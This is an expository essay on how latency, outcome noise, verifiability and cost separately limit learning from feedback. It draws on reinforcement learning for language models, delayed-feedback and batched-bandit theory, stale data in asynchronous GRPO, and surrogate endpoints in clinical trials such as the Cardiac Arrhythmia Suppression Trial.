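# Latency, noise, verifiability and cost as separate dimensions of learning feedback

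## What learning from feedback requires, and four ways it can be hard

Learning from feedback means trying something, seeing how it turned out and adjusting. Much of the recent progress in artificial intelligence depends on it, but that progress has been uneven. A program can teach itself superhuman chess in hours, while self-driving cars took two decades. People often explain this by dividing domains into fast ones, where results come back at once and a system can practise millions of times, and slow ones, where results take months and it can't.

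The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, attributes the digital world's lead over the physical one to faster iteration. *Lab vs. Life*, on the blog Second Thoughts, illustrates the contrast with two examples. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, needed three hours to become better at chess than any human in history. Waymo's driverless cars trace back about twenty years, with painstaking field trials at every stage. The two cases also differ in the harm a failure can do, since a car crash can kill, and in how clearly success is defined, since no rulebook settles whether a car drove well the way the rules of chess settle who won. The comparison alone cannot show which of these differences slowed the cars' development.

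Other domains fit the scale badly. A reader can react to a paragraph in under a minute, but the reaction is subjective and the next reader may have the opposite one. Finding quicker or cheaper readers would not make the writing easier to judge. Clinical trials have the reverse problem, because whether a patient survived is a matter of fact but may not be known until years after the first dose. In a large physics experiment, specialists can check the result closely and mostly come to agree on it, but a main obstacle is that the apparatus can cost billions.

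### The learning loop

A learner has a policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do. In a language model, the policy is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how likely each next word is. A trial is one attempt at a task, followed by a result the learner can learn from. If the attempt is a sequence of actions, such as a whole game, it is usually called an episode. A verifier, which may be a program, a person or an instrument, gives the attempt a score, called the reward. An update then changes the policy so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more likely.

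A round is one cycle of running trials, seeing their results and changing the policy. It can include many trials, as when a model writes a thousand answers in parallel and updates once on all the scores. A thousand rounds of one trial each would use the same number of attempts, but each attempt could build on the one before, whereas all attempts in a single round come from the same policy, before any update.

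Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this loop. Its goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average score over the tasks the learner may meet and the attempts it may make. Nobody has to demonstrate the right behaviour, because the learner needs only a score for what it did. But the policy can only become as good as the scores allow.

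People are one source of scores for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, then use its predictions to train the policy. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a simpler method, in which a verification function replaces the preference model and gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives typical checks: exact-match answers in mathematics, unit tests for code (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right one), and overlap thresholds for outlining objects in images. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checkers,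 database lookups and the outcomes of games. Many tasks can't be scored by such checks, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) concerns tasks for which an exact reference answer may not exist or may not suffice.

Scores still have to become an update, and a raw score is hard to interpret: a pass means little on a question that the policy always gets right. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, handles this by training an extra network, the critic, to estimate how well the policy can expect to do. The critic is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage relative to its group:

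advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy generates eight answers, two of them correct, and each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less so, while two other terms in the formula limit the size of the step and keep the policy near a reference model. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65. This fits a remark in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the hardest prompts, where only a few attempts succeed, can provide a strong training signal. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns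 nothing from the group's scores.

### Four dimensions of feedback

Latency is the clock time between an action and feedback on it. Outcome noise is chance variation in results when a learner repeats the same policy. Verifiability is how closely the available check tracks what people want. Cost is what each trial uses up, such as money, computing power or staff time, plus any damage when an attempt goes wrong.

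Each of these can change while the others stay put. Take a model that writes programs and learns from unit tests.

- To change only latency, hold every test result in a queue for a week before releasing it. The scores are the same and so is the computing bill, but the model now gets about fifty rounds a year.
- For noise, let the programs play poker against a fixed opponent for the same length of time. The record of who won is accurate, the result is prompt and the price is unchanged, yet a good program loses many hands and a bad one wins some.
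- For verifiability, replace the tests that probe difficult cases with an equal number of easy ones. Faulty programs now pass, as quickly and as repeatably as before.
- For cost, add a licence fee of $10,000 per run. The results are as prompt and as trustworthy as ever, and hardly anyone can afford them.

Noise and verifiability are the two dimensions most easily confused, since both can give a good attempt a bad score. The poker program did lose the hand, and the verifier recorded the loss correctly, so its bad score came from noise. When a faulty program passes weak tests, the verifier is wrong, and its errors may be random or systematic. Some noise comes from the policy rather than the world. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and GRPO depends on that variation.

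Feedback can also be sparse, meaning that each trial gives the learner little information. A sparse reward comes rarely, often only once at the end of an episode. Rewards in RLVR are usually sparse. In the set-up that *F-GRPO* (2026) describes, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that typically only the last token (a word or piece of a word) receives a reward. Sparseness can also vary by itself. The same fifty unit tests, run at the same time for the same money, can return a single pass or fail or a list of which tests failed, and the list gives the learner more to work with.

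### The speed-limit argument

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the external world puts a speed limit on AI. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products with those methods, and the spread of those products through society. They grant that general methods have made some applications, such as translation, almost trivial to build, but they see no such trend in consequential applications that are hard to simulate and in which errors do serious harm.

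Narayanan and Kapoor's main case is self-driving, which developed much like AlphaZero's self-play: better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produced better data, and the data improved the software. The loop took over two decades instead of a few hours because safety limited how far each iteration could scale up from the last. Booking travel or serving customers is far less dangerous, but mistakes there still cost enough that letting an agent learn on the job is not straightforward. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so the loop has to run in each sector and perhaps in each firm, and privacy concerns restrict how data can be pooled. New knowledge in fields from medicine to economic policy will probably require experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hard limits here, because societies probably will not allow such experiments to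 scale up rapidly, and they think societies should not.

In his slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarizes the argument: learning from the internet is over, and AI now "needs to learn by doing". The claim is more about effects on society than laboratory results. In a later commentary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect slow impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

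"Speed limit" is a narrow name for these problems, since the essay's cases involve all four dimensions. Drug testing is slow and costly. Legal filings are hard to verify because they have no single correct answer and reasonable people disagree about strategy. Election forecasts, in the essay's account, are limited by noise, meaning error that no forecaster can remove. Verifiability was also the problem with a sepsis predictor from the company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but one of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, information that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. Faster validation would not have helped, because the validation measured the wrong thing.

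Narayanan has since distinguished the cost of errors from the difficulty of collecting data. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, he calls the two "related but distinct". He says this is why tools that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop, since a poor report wastes some reading time while a wrong purchase spends real money. He also says that the thesis would be weakened if skills carried over from games to open-ended tasks, or if simulations became truly convincing. Cotra finds such transfer plausible. She suggests that after ten million attempts at video games, a system might need only ten thousand real examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. Transfer of that kind would reduce the number of real-world trials needed, but each trial would be as slow and costly as before.

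### Verifier's law

Wei focuses on how hard it is to check a solution. Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes many attempts to fill in but only a moment to confirm. Other tasks are harder to verify than to solve. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. The difficulty of checking also depends on preparation, because having an answer key or a thorough set of test cases in advance makes a laborious check quick.

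His verifier's law is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He means more by "verifiable" than the word means above, and lists five properties that only partly match the four dimensions.

- Objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees what good solutions are, belongs to verifiability.
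- Fast to verify, within a few seconds, is latency. Wei counts the time that the check takes, whereas latency also includes the time for the attempt to play out.
- Scalable to verify means that many solutions can go through the check at once. This governs how many trials fit in a round, so it partly makes up for a long latency without shortening it.
- Low noise, in Wei's definition, is a tight correlation between the check and the quality of the solution. That mixes two dimensions. Chance in the outcome weakens the correlation and so does a bad verifier, but more trials reliably cure only the former.
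- Continuous reward, which makes it easy to rank many solutions to one problem, concerns how much a single trial tells.

Wei's list has no separate entry for cost, whereas Narayanan includes the cost of errors. A car crash test shows why the omission matters. The collision takes a fraction of a second, instruments record its forces on a continuous scale, engineers agree on the readings, and a company with enough rigs could run many tests at once, but each test destroys a car. Wei's leading example, Google's AlphaEvolve, does not reveal this problem. It searches by guess-and-check for answers to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, and a wrong guess wastes only a little computing.

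Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the inference considerably, because if hard-to-verify tasks seldom become benchmarks, we can't judge from solved benchmarks how well AI does on such tasks.

### Six domains compared

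The ratings below are rough judgments of typical cases, not measurements. In the row on drugs, a phase 3 trial is a large late-stage study of a treatment in patients. For a learner that proposes drugs, the entire study counts as one trial.

| Domain | Latency | Outcome noise | Verifiability | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-tested code | Seconds to minutes | Low | High, as far as the tests reach | Very low |
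| Essays | Minutes | Low: the text stays the same | Low: readers disagree | Low |
| Online advertising | Seconds for clicks, weeks for some sales | Very high for each viewer | High for clicks, lower for lasting effect | Very low |
| Phase 3 drug trials | Years | Moderate, after averaging over patients | High for outcomes such as survival | Very high |
| Robotics | Seconds to minutes | Moderate | High for lifting a block, lower for tidying a room | Moderate: wear, breakage, supervision |
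| Large physics experiments | Years | Low, after averaging over many events | High | Extreme |

Sorting feedback by speed alone would put code, essays, robotics and most advertising in the same group, though a developer would face a different difficulty in each. People still use the fast-slow contrast partly because latency and cost often rise together, as they do in drug and physics research, where longer studies require more years of staff salaries.

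Researchers can sometimes reduce one difficulty by accepting more of another. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that many fast, unreliable tests run in parallel can yield results about as reliable as those of a slower test. This shortens latency, but each test is noisier and more trials are needed. It works when the errors are random and independent. If a thousand quick readers all prefer a confident essay to a correct one, their ratings will agree closely, but the average will be no closer to the truth than any single rating.

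## How delay limits the number of learning rounds

Running more trials at once does not make any of them finish sooner. Suppose doctors give 10,000 patients one of two treatments and check on each patient after two years. The learner here chooses treatments rather than designing a drug, so each patient counts as one trial. The study yields 10,000 results, but they all come too late to change anyone's treatment, so it amounts to one round. With 100,000 patients the answer would be more precise, and it would still be one round. In ten years the doctors can complete at most five:

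number of rounds ≤ time available ÷ latency

Using a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the late outcome, would raise this limit, but enrolling more patients would not. Doctors who enrolled patients continuously could revise the treatment every month as results came in, but each revision would use results from patients treated two years earlier. A sequence in which each attempt builds on the result of the one before would still have at most five attempts.

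Having fewer rounds matters more for some problems than for others. Some need only a few rounds if each contains enough trials, but in others no number of parallel trials makes up for a missing round.

### Regret when results arrive late

In the standard theory of delayed feedback, a learner plays K episodes, and the result of each one arrives some number of episodes later. The total delay, D, is the sum of these delays. Theorists measure delay in episodes rather than hours, so a wait of one day counts as 100 if the learner plays 100 episodes a day.

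*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies learning when an adversary fixes the delays and costs of every episode in advance. The costs can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The learner's regret is its total cost minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. If the delayed feedback reveals the cost of every action, including those the learner did not take, the best achievable regret grows roughly as √(K + D), where K is the number of episodes and D is the sum of their delays.

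With K = 10,000 and no delay, √(K + D) is 100. If every result arrives 100 episodes late, D is 1,000,000 and the square root is about 1,005, roughly ten times as large.

A simple way to arrive at this figure is to have 101 copies of an ordinary algorithm take turns, so that each copy has its last result before it plays again. Over 10,000 episodes, each copy plays about 99 and learns only from those, so its regret is about √99, or 9.95. The total regret of the 101 copies is about 1,005.

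This method works poorly when delays are uneven, because the longest delay sets the number of copies. If 9,999 results arrive immediately and one arrives only at the end, the learner needs about 10,000 copies, and each plays once. Lancewicki and colleagues instead run one learner that updates whenever results arrive. Its regret depends on the sum of the delays, D, which is only about 10,000 here, so √(K + D) is about 141.

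Playing more episodes per day does not help against such an adversary, which can hold the costs steady for as long as results take to arrive and then change them. The learner then learns no more from a hundred results in one stretch than from one. Doubling the rate doubles K and also doubles each delay, because delays are counted in episodes. The total delay D therefore quadruples, K + D roughly quadruples, and the regret doubles, so the average regret per episode stays the same. That average is about one divided by the square root of the number of rounds, or 0.1 for 99 rounds, whether the learner plays ten thousand episodes or ten million.

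Learners usually see only the costs of the actions they took. For that case, Lancewicki and colleagues could prove only a bound of (K + D)^(2/3), which is about 10,070 in the example. If an episode can cost at most 1, this bound guarantees nothing, because the learner could not lose more than 10,000. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) brought the bound back down to about √(K + D).

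These formulas leave out the size of the problem. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, quote a lower bound that includes it. If an episode has H steps and the learner can meet S situations with A actions in each, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

H√(SAK) + H√D

Only the first term grows with the number of situations and actions. With 100 situations, 10 actions and the same K and D as before, √(SAK) is about 3,160 and √D is 1,000, so the delay adds about a third to the regret instead of multiplying it by ten. Delay matters relatively less in a large problem because the learner would need many episodes even with instant results. The algorithm Kulkarni and colleagues propose matches this bound in S, A, K and D, but its regret grows faster than the bound as the number of steps increases.

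Delay does much less damage when the environment stays the same. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the rules of the environment are fixed and that delays are random with a finite average. The number of outstanding results then stays close to the average delay. If the average delay is 100 episodes, the learner is missing about 100 results whether it has run 10,000 episodes or a million. Howson and colleagues prove that delay adds a term to the regret that is proportional to the average delay and does not keep growing with the number of episodes. The proof covers both a learner that updates as soon as any result arrives and one that waits until enough results have accumulated.

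The extra term can still be large. The average delay is multiplied by at least H × S × A, so with ten steps, 100 situations and ten actions, a delay of 100 episodes gives a term of at least a million. A learner that can lose at most 1 per step can lose at most 100,000 over 10,000 episodes of ten steps. The result therefore shows that delay eventually stops mattering, but this may take a very large number of episodes.

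### How a few rounds can be enough

A learner needs few rounds if the environment is stable and all the options are known from the start. The standard model of this setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The learner has a fixed set of options, called arms, and each pull of an arm gives a reward that varies randomly around that arm's average. In the batched version, the learner makes T pulls in M rounds and sees the rewards only when a round ends. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) works out how the regret depends on M and presents an algorithm called batched successive elimination.

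1. Before starting, decide after how many pulls each round will end.
2. In every round except the last, pull each surviving arm equally often.
3. When the round ends, compare the average rewards and discard every arm that trails the leader by more than chance could plausibly explain. The permitted margin shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pulls per arm.
4. In the last round, pull only the arm with the best average so far.

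The timing of the rounds matters most. Suppose a learner has two arms, two rounds and T = 1,000,000 pulls. A long first round wastes many pulls on the worse arm, and the regret can be as large as the length of the round. A short first round may leave the learner unable to tell the arms apart. After n pulls, the learner may miss a gap smaller than about 1/√n, and choosing the wrong arm for the remaining pulls then adds up to T/√n of regret. The two losses are equal when n = T^(2/3), which is 10,000. At that length, the first round adds at most about 10,000 of regret, and missing a gap of 0.01 for the remaining pulls also adds about 10,000.

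With more rounds, the same balancing applies at each boundary. Gao and colleagues show that the worst-case regret grows as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)), times the square root of the number of arms. For a million pulls, ignoring constants and the number of arms, this gives:

| Rounds | Exponent | Regret | Pulls completed when each round ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
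| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000; 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 |
| One per pull | 1/2 | 1,000 | every pull |

The second round removes 99% of the regret, and with four rounds the learner's regret is within a factor of 1.6 of what it would be if it saw every reward immediately. With M rounds, the exponent of T in the regret exceeds one half by 1/(2(2^M − 1)), so each further round roughly halves the excess. To keep the regret within a constant factor of that level, 2^M must be about as large as log T, so M must be about log log T. This grows so slowly that squaring the number of pulls, from a million to a trillion, adds only one round.

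Gao and colleagues also prove that order log log T rounds are necessary, and that a learner gains essentially nothing by choosing the length of each round as it goes along. The log log T figure applies to the worst case, in which the gap Δ between the arms is the size that hurts the learner most. When the gaps are large, a learner that sees every reward at once has regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, far below √T, and matching that takes close to log T rounds. With M rounds, the regret is on the order of T^(1/M)/Δ. For a million pulls, that is 1,000/Δ with two rounds, 100/Δ with three and 10/Δ with six.

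### Clinical trials that change as they run

Gao and colleagues give clinical trials, crowdsourcing, marketing and simulations as examples of batching. In a conventional clinical trial, researchers fix the treatments and the share of patients for each in advance, and learn from the results once. In an adaptive trial, they plan interim analyses at which they may drop a treatment that is doing badly or assign more new patients to one that is doing well. This resembles successive elimination with a small M. In a platform trial, several treatments share one protocol and usually one control group, and researchers can add new treatments while the trial is running instead of setting up a separate study for each.

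For 10,000 patients, the formula gives a worst-case regret of 10,000 with one round, about 460 with two, 190 with three and 140 with four, compared with 100 if every outcome were known immediately. Most of the benefit comes from the first interim analysis. If the outcome takes two years to appear, each additional round lengthens the trial by two years. The formula includes regret only for patients in the trial, but a fourth round would also delay the answer for people outside it, for a small reduction in regret.

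The formula also omits constants that matter at this scale. With two rounds, the first would contain about 460 patients, or 230 per treatment. The cut-off that Gao and colleagues use in their proof would drop a treatment only if it trailed the other by about 0.7 standard deviations, a very large difference for a medical treatment. The cut-off has to be this large because the guarantee covers every possible set of arms. Statisticians planning a real trial would set a smaller one and accept a known risk of error.

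Doctors may also want to know which treatment suits which patient. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) analyses this version of the problem, in which the better of two treatments depends on the patient's characteristics. The best timing for the rounds then depends on the share of patients for whom the two treatments are almost equally good, which researchers seldom know before the trial. A learner that updates after every patient can adapt to this share during the trial without extra regret, but one with a small fixed number of rounds has to set the length of the first round in advance and may make it far too long or too short. Jiang and Ma prove that its regret then exceeds that of a learner that knew this share from the start by a factor that grows as a power of T, the number of patients. With on the order of log log T rounds, the gap disappears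 apart from logarithmic factors.

### When a few rounds are not enough

A bandit learner can manage with four rounds because every arm is available from the start and the learner only has to compare them. In other problems, the best option often does not exist at the start. A chemist, for example, chooses the next molecule to make after seeing how the last one behaved. Testing ten thousand variants of the first molecule in parallel may identify the best variant, but not the molecule the chemist would have designed three steps later.

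The same difficulty arises when actions have lasting consequences, because early choices determine which situations the learner sees later. For example, a task might have 20 steps with ten possible actions at each, where only one action is right and a wrong one ends the episode. A learner with a single round would have to try every sequence, which takes 10^20 episodes. With 1,000 episodes per round, it can try every combination of the next three actions, keep the one that survives and continue from there, finishing in seven rounds and about 6,000 episodes. With ten episodes per round, it advances one step at a time and needs 20 rounds but only 200 episodes. Parallel trials can replace rounds here, but each extra step covered in a round multiplies the number of episodes in that round by ten.

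Two research areas study this trade-off. In deployment-efficient reinforcement learning, researchers try to find a good policy while deploying as few different policies as possible to collect data, because each one may need a safety review or a software release. In multi-batch reinforcement learning, they fix the number of rounds and study how low the regret can go. The 20-step example shows why the answer for bandits does not apply here. The number of rounds has to grow with the length of the task, unless the learner can run exponentially many episodes per round.

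Kulkarni and colleagues report a related drawback in problems where the learner describes situations by a list of known features and an adversary sets the losses. The best earlier algorithm that was practical to compute kept each policy unchanged for about √K episodes to measure how often it reached different situations. Its regret grew as K^(3/4). Over 10,000 episodes, it would use 100 policies for 100 episodes each and have regret on the order of 1,000, instead of the 100 that √K would give.

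Kulkarni and colleagues' own algorithm changes the policy after every episode and evaluates each policy later, using episodes played by its successors. It discards some of those episodes at random so that the rest have the same statistics as episodes played by the old policy, which works as long as the policy changes only a little at a time. They treat the late evaluation as delayed feedback. This brings the regret back to the order of √K, so in this setting, acting on late information adds much less regret than keeping the policy fixed until the information arrives.

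Delayed results can also be less useful if the world changes before they arrive. A clothing shop that orders a year ahead may learn what customers wanted last winter, but that helps only if they want something similar next winter. In the adversarial model, a delay as long as the whole learning period makes D about K², so √(K + D) is about K, and the learner may do no better than it would with no results.

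Limited memory can also increase the number of rounds a learner needs. The four-round result assumes that the learner remembers how every arm performed. In *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that can carry only W bits from one round to the next. To approach the usual √T regret, this learner needs at least on the order of K/W rounds, where K is the number of arms. With 1,000 arms and 20 bits, enough to count to a million, that is about 50 rounds, ignoring constant factors. This is unlikely to matter in a clinical trial with three treatments, but advertising systems compare very large numbers of options, and Huang and colleagues note that storing figures for each in fast memory can be expensive.

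### Stale results in language-model training

In all these models, a late result remains a correct fact about an arm or an action. In language model training, it also describes a policy that may no longer exist. GRPO assigns each answer an advantage, which is used to make that answer more or less likely, starting from the policy that wrote it. After several updates, the model might hardly ever write such an answer, and applying the same advantage can have a quite different effect. Developers call such results stale and measure this as lag, the number of updates between the policy that wrote an answer and the one now learning from it.

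Lag arises even if the verifier takes only milliseconds, because long answers take time to write. In synchronous training, every processor waits until the slowest answer in the batch is finished. In asynchronous training, some processors keep writing answers while others update the model. This avoids the idle time, but many answers then come from older versions of the model. To compensate, the update weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. A clipping rule, typically with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, restricts how far this ratio can drive the update.

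Lag can ruin a training run even when early scores look good. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the configured lag. At a lag of one update, its score on an evaluation benchmark stayed near 0.30. At a lag of eight, the score rose to about 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. A modified clipping rule, which tightens the limits for the tokens whose probabilities have changed most, did better. Its strongest version also reduced differences between the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them. That version's best score on a mathematics competition was 34.8% at lag eight, compared with 35.8% at lag one.

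In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much lag training can tolerate. They trained two small Llama models with plain GRPO, varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates between deliveries of fresh weights to the processors that generate answers. The table gives the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

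| Updates between deliveries | Learning rate 1 millionth | 0.5 millionths | 0.2 millionths | 0.1 millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run survived depended on the product of the learning rate and the interval. Every run with a product of 1.6 millionths or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 millionths or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore halves the largest safe learning rate. Most combinations ran only once, and Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest delivery of weights, so the agreement between rows is less exact than it looks. The product is roughly how far the policy can move before it gets fresh answers. Developers can cover that distance in many small updates or a few large ones, but moving the policy further requires another round.

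Models can still learn from stale answers. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse to one kind of update, which lowers the probability of tokens in below-average answers when those tokens are already unlikely under the current policy. These updates destabilize the model. The usual clipping limits also discard much of the useful signal in stale answers, and widening them to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning.

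A small lag may not make the answers themselves worse. In data from the training system *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of fresh answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of answers that were one update old. The gap disappeared in comparisons between problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the next update happens, so older answers tend to be for harder problems. These data measure the quality of the answers, not their effect on a model trained on them, so they do not contradict the collapses at higher lag.

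Developers can save time by training on older answers, but each update may then achieve less. In tests of the training system *RLAX* (2025), accepting older answers cut the average time per update from 75 seconds to 45, which raised the number of updates per hour from 48 to 80. This speeds up learning if an update from older answers achieves more than 60% of what a fresh one does, and in this case the reward did rise faster per hour. The effect on accuracy varied with the workload.

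Some staleness doesn't make training any faster. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing more lag slowed early learning in a model with eight billion parameters, most clearly at a lag of eight. The paper separates the lag that builds up while an answer is being written from the lag that builds up while a finished answer waits in a queue. When answers arrive faster than the trainer can use them, the queue grows and the answers in it age, but the trainer works no faster. Discarding the oldest answers would remove too many long ones, which tend to belong to harder problems. Li and colleagues instead discard only the surplus, and they give less weight to writing lag if the current model assigns the early part of the answer about the same probability as before. On mathematics problems, this method matched the accuracy of synchronous training with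 47% less processor time.

These lags come from computing and last minutes. If each result took a month to arrive, as it might for a model that learned from a product's sales, the same tolerance for lag would determine how fast the model could be trained. A developer who waited for every result could make one update a month, while one whose set-up stayed stable up to a lag of eight updates could make about eight. Collecting more sales figures each month would make those updates more accurate but would not increase their number.

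## Early substitutes for late outcomes

A surrogate shortens latency, allowing more rounds in the same time. Doctors testing a cancer drug might check after three months whether tumours have shrunk, instead of waiting two years to see who survives. In ten years they could then complete forty rounds rather than five. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) quotes a report that most online experiments at technology companies run for two weeks or less, although the companies mainly want to know the long-term effect. Some AI systems learn their own early estimates, called value functions, which predict the reward still to come.

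A surrogate that occurs more often than the outcome it replaces can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs, which may decide whether the trial is feasible (Prentice, 1989, *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*). If 2% of patients die within a year but tumours grow in 40%, the trial will record twenty times as many cases of tumour growth as deaths.

Using an early surrogate for a late outcome makes the feedback less verifiable. An instrument may measure a tumour perfectly, but a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, which is what they want. A learner that trains on the surrogate may even learn to improve it without improving the outcome.

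### Prentice's criterion

Prentice wanted a surrogate to support a valid conclusion about the real outcome. Under his definition, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. To make this usable, he proposed a criterion: once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

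where λ is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S(t) is the record of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. For an outcome Y that doctors record only once, the equivalent is P(Y | S, x) = P(Y | S). The chance of death under a treatment is then an average over the possible values of the surrogate:

P(Y | x) = Σ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | x)

The treatment x appears only in the last factor, so a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged must leave the death rate unchanged too. Prentice also requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome.

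Correlation is a much weaker condition. Suppose an irregular heartbeat raises a patient's risk of death, and a drug makes irregular heartbeats much rarer but is toxic enough to add five percentage points to everyone's risk.

| Heartbeat | Share without drug | Deaths without drug | Share with drug | Deaths with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 80% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Regular | 20% | 4% | 80% | 9% |
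| All patients | 100% | 8.8% | 100% | 10.2% |

In both groups, the death rate is six percentage points higher among patients with an irregular heartbeat. A researcher who knew only the death rates without the drug would predict that it cuts deaths from 8.8% to 5.2%, but it raises them to 10.2%. The criterion fails because patients with the same heartbeat die more often if they take the drug. Prentice similarly warns that tumour shrinkage cannot stand in for survival if a cancer treatment has life-threatening side effects.

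The prediction can also fail when the drug has no side effects. Suppose half the patients have badly scarred hearts, which cause an irregular heartbeat and a 12% risk of death, and the others have a regular heartbeat and a 4% risk. A drug that makes every heartbeat regular but does not heal the scars saves nobody, and 8% of patients die with or without it. The criterion fails too, because among patients with a regular heartbeat, 8% die on the drug and 4% die off it. In *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, Kallus and Mao (2020) make the general point that ruling out a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome is not enough if something unmeasured influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

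Whether a measure qualifies as a surrogate depends on which treatments researchers compare. Prentice suggests that blood pressure may serve as a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in comparisons of cholesterol-lowering drugs.

Even for a single kind of treatment, a suitable measure may be hard to define. Prentice considers using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. It also has to be narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first condition makes the second harder to meet.

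Testing the criterion requires the late outcomes that the surrogate is supposed to replace. Athey and colleagues point out that the criterion has no testable implications if researchers never observe the treatment and the outcome in the same people. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that it is equivalent to Prentice's definition only for outcomes with two possible values.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

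In the late 1980s, a large American trial tested a surrogate against the outcome it was meant to predict. Some people who survive a heart attack have ventricular premature complexes, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Pratt and Moye write in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the trial's hypothesis was that suppressing these beats would reduce the risk of death from arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

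Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, which planned to randomize 4,400 patients, according to a copy of the trial's registration, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. In the first of two stages, patients took one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, while doctors used portable heart recorders to see whether the extra beats stopped. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only these patients went on to the second stage, where they were randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Of these patients, 1,455 entered the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo, and the other 272 entered the moricizine comparison.

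In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that in the final analysis, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death doctors had hoped to prevent. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts one-year survival at 90% with the drugs and 95% with placebo, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

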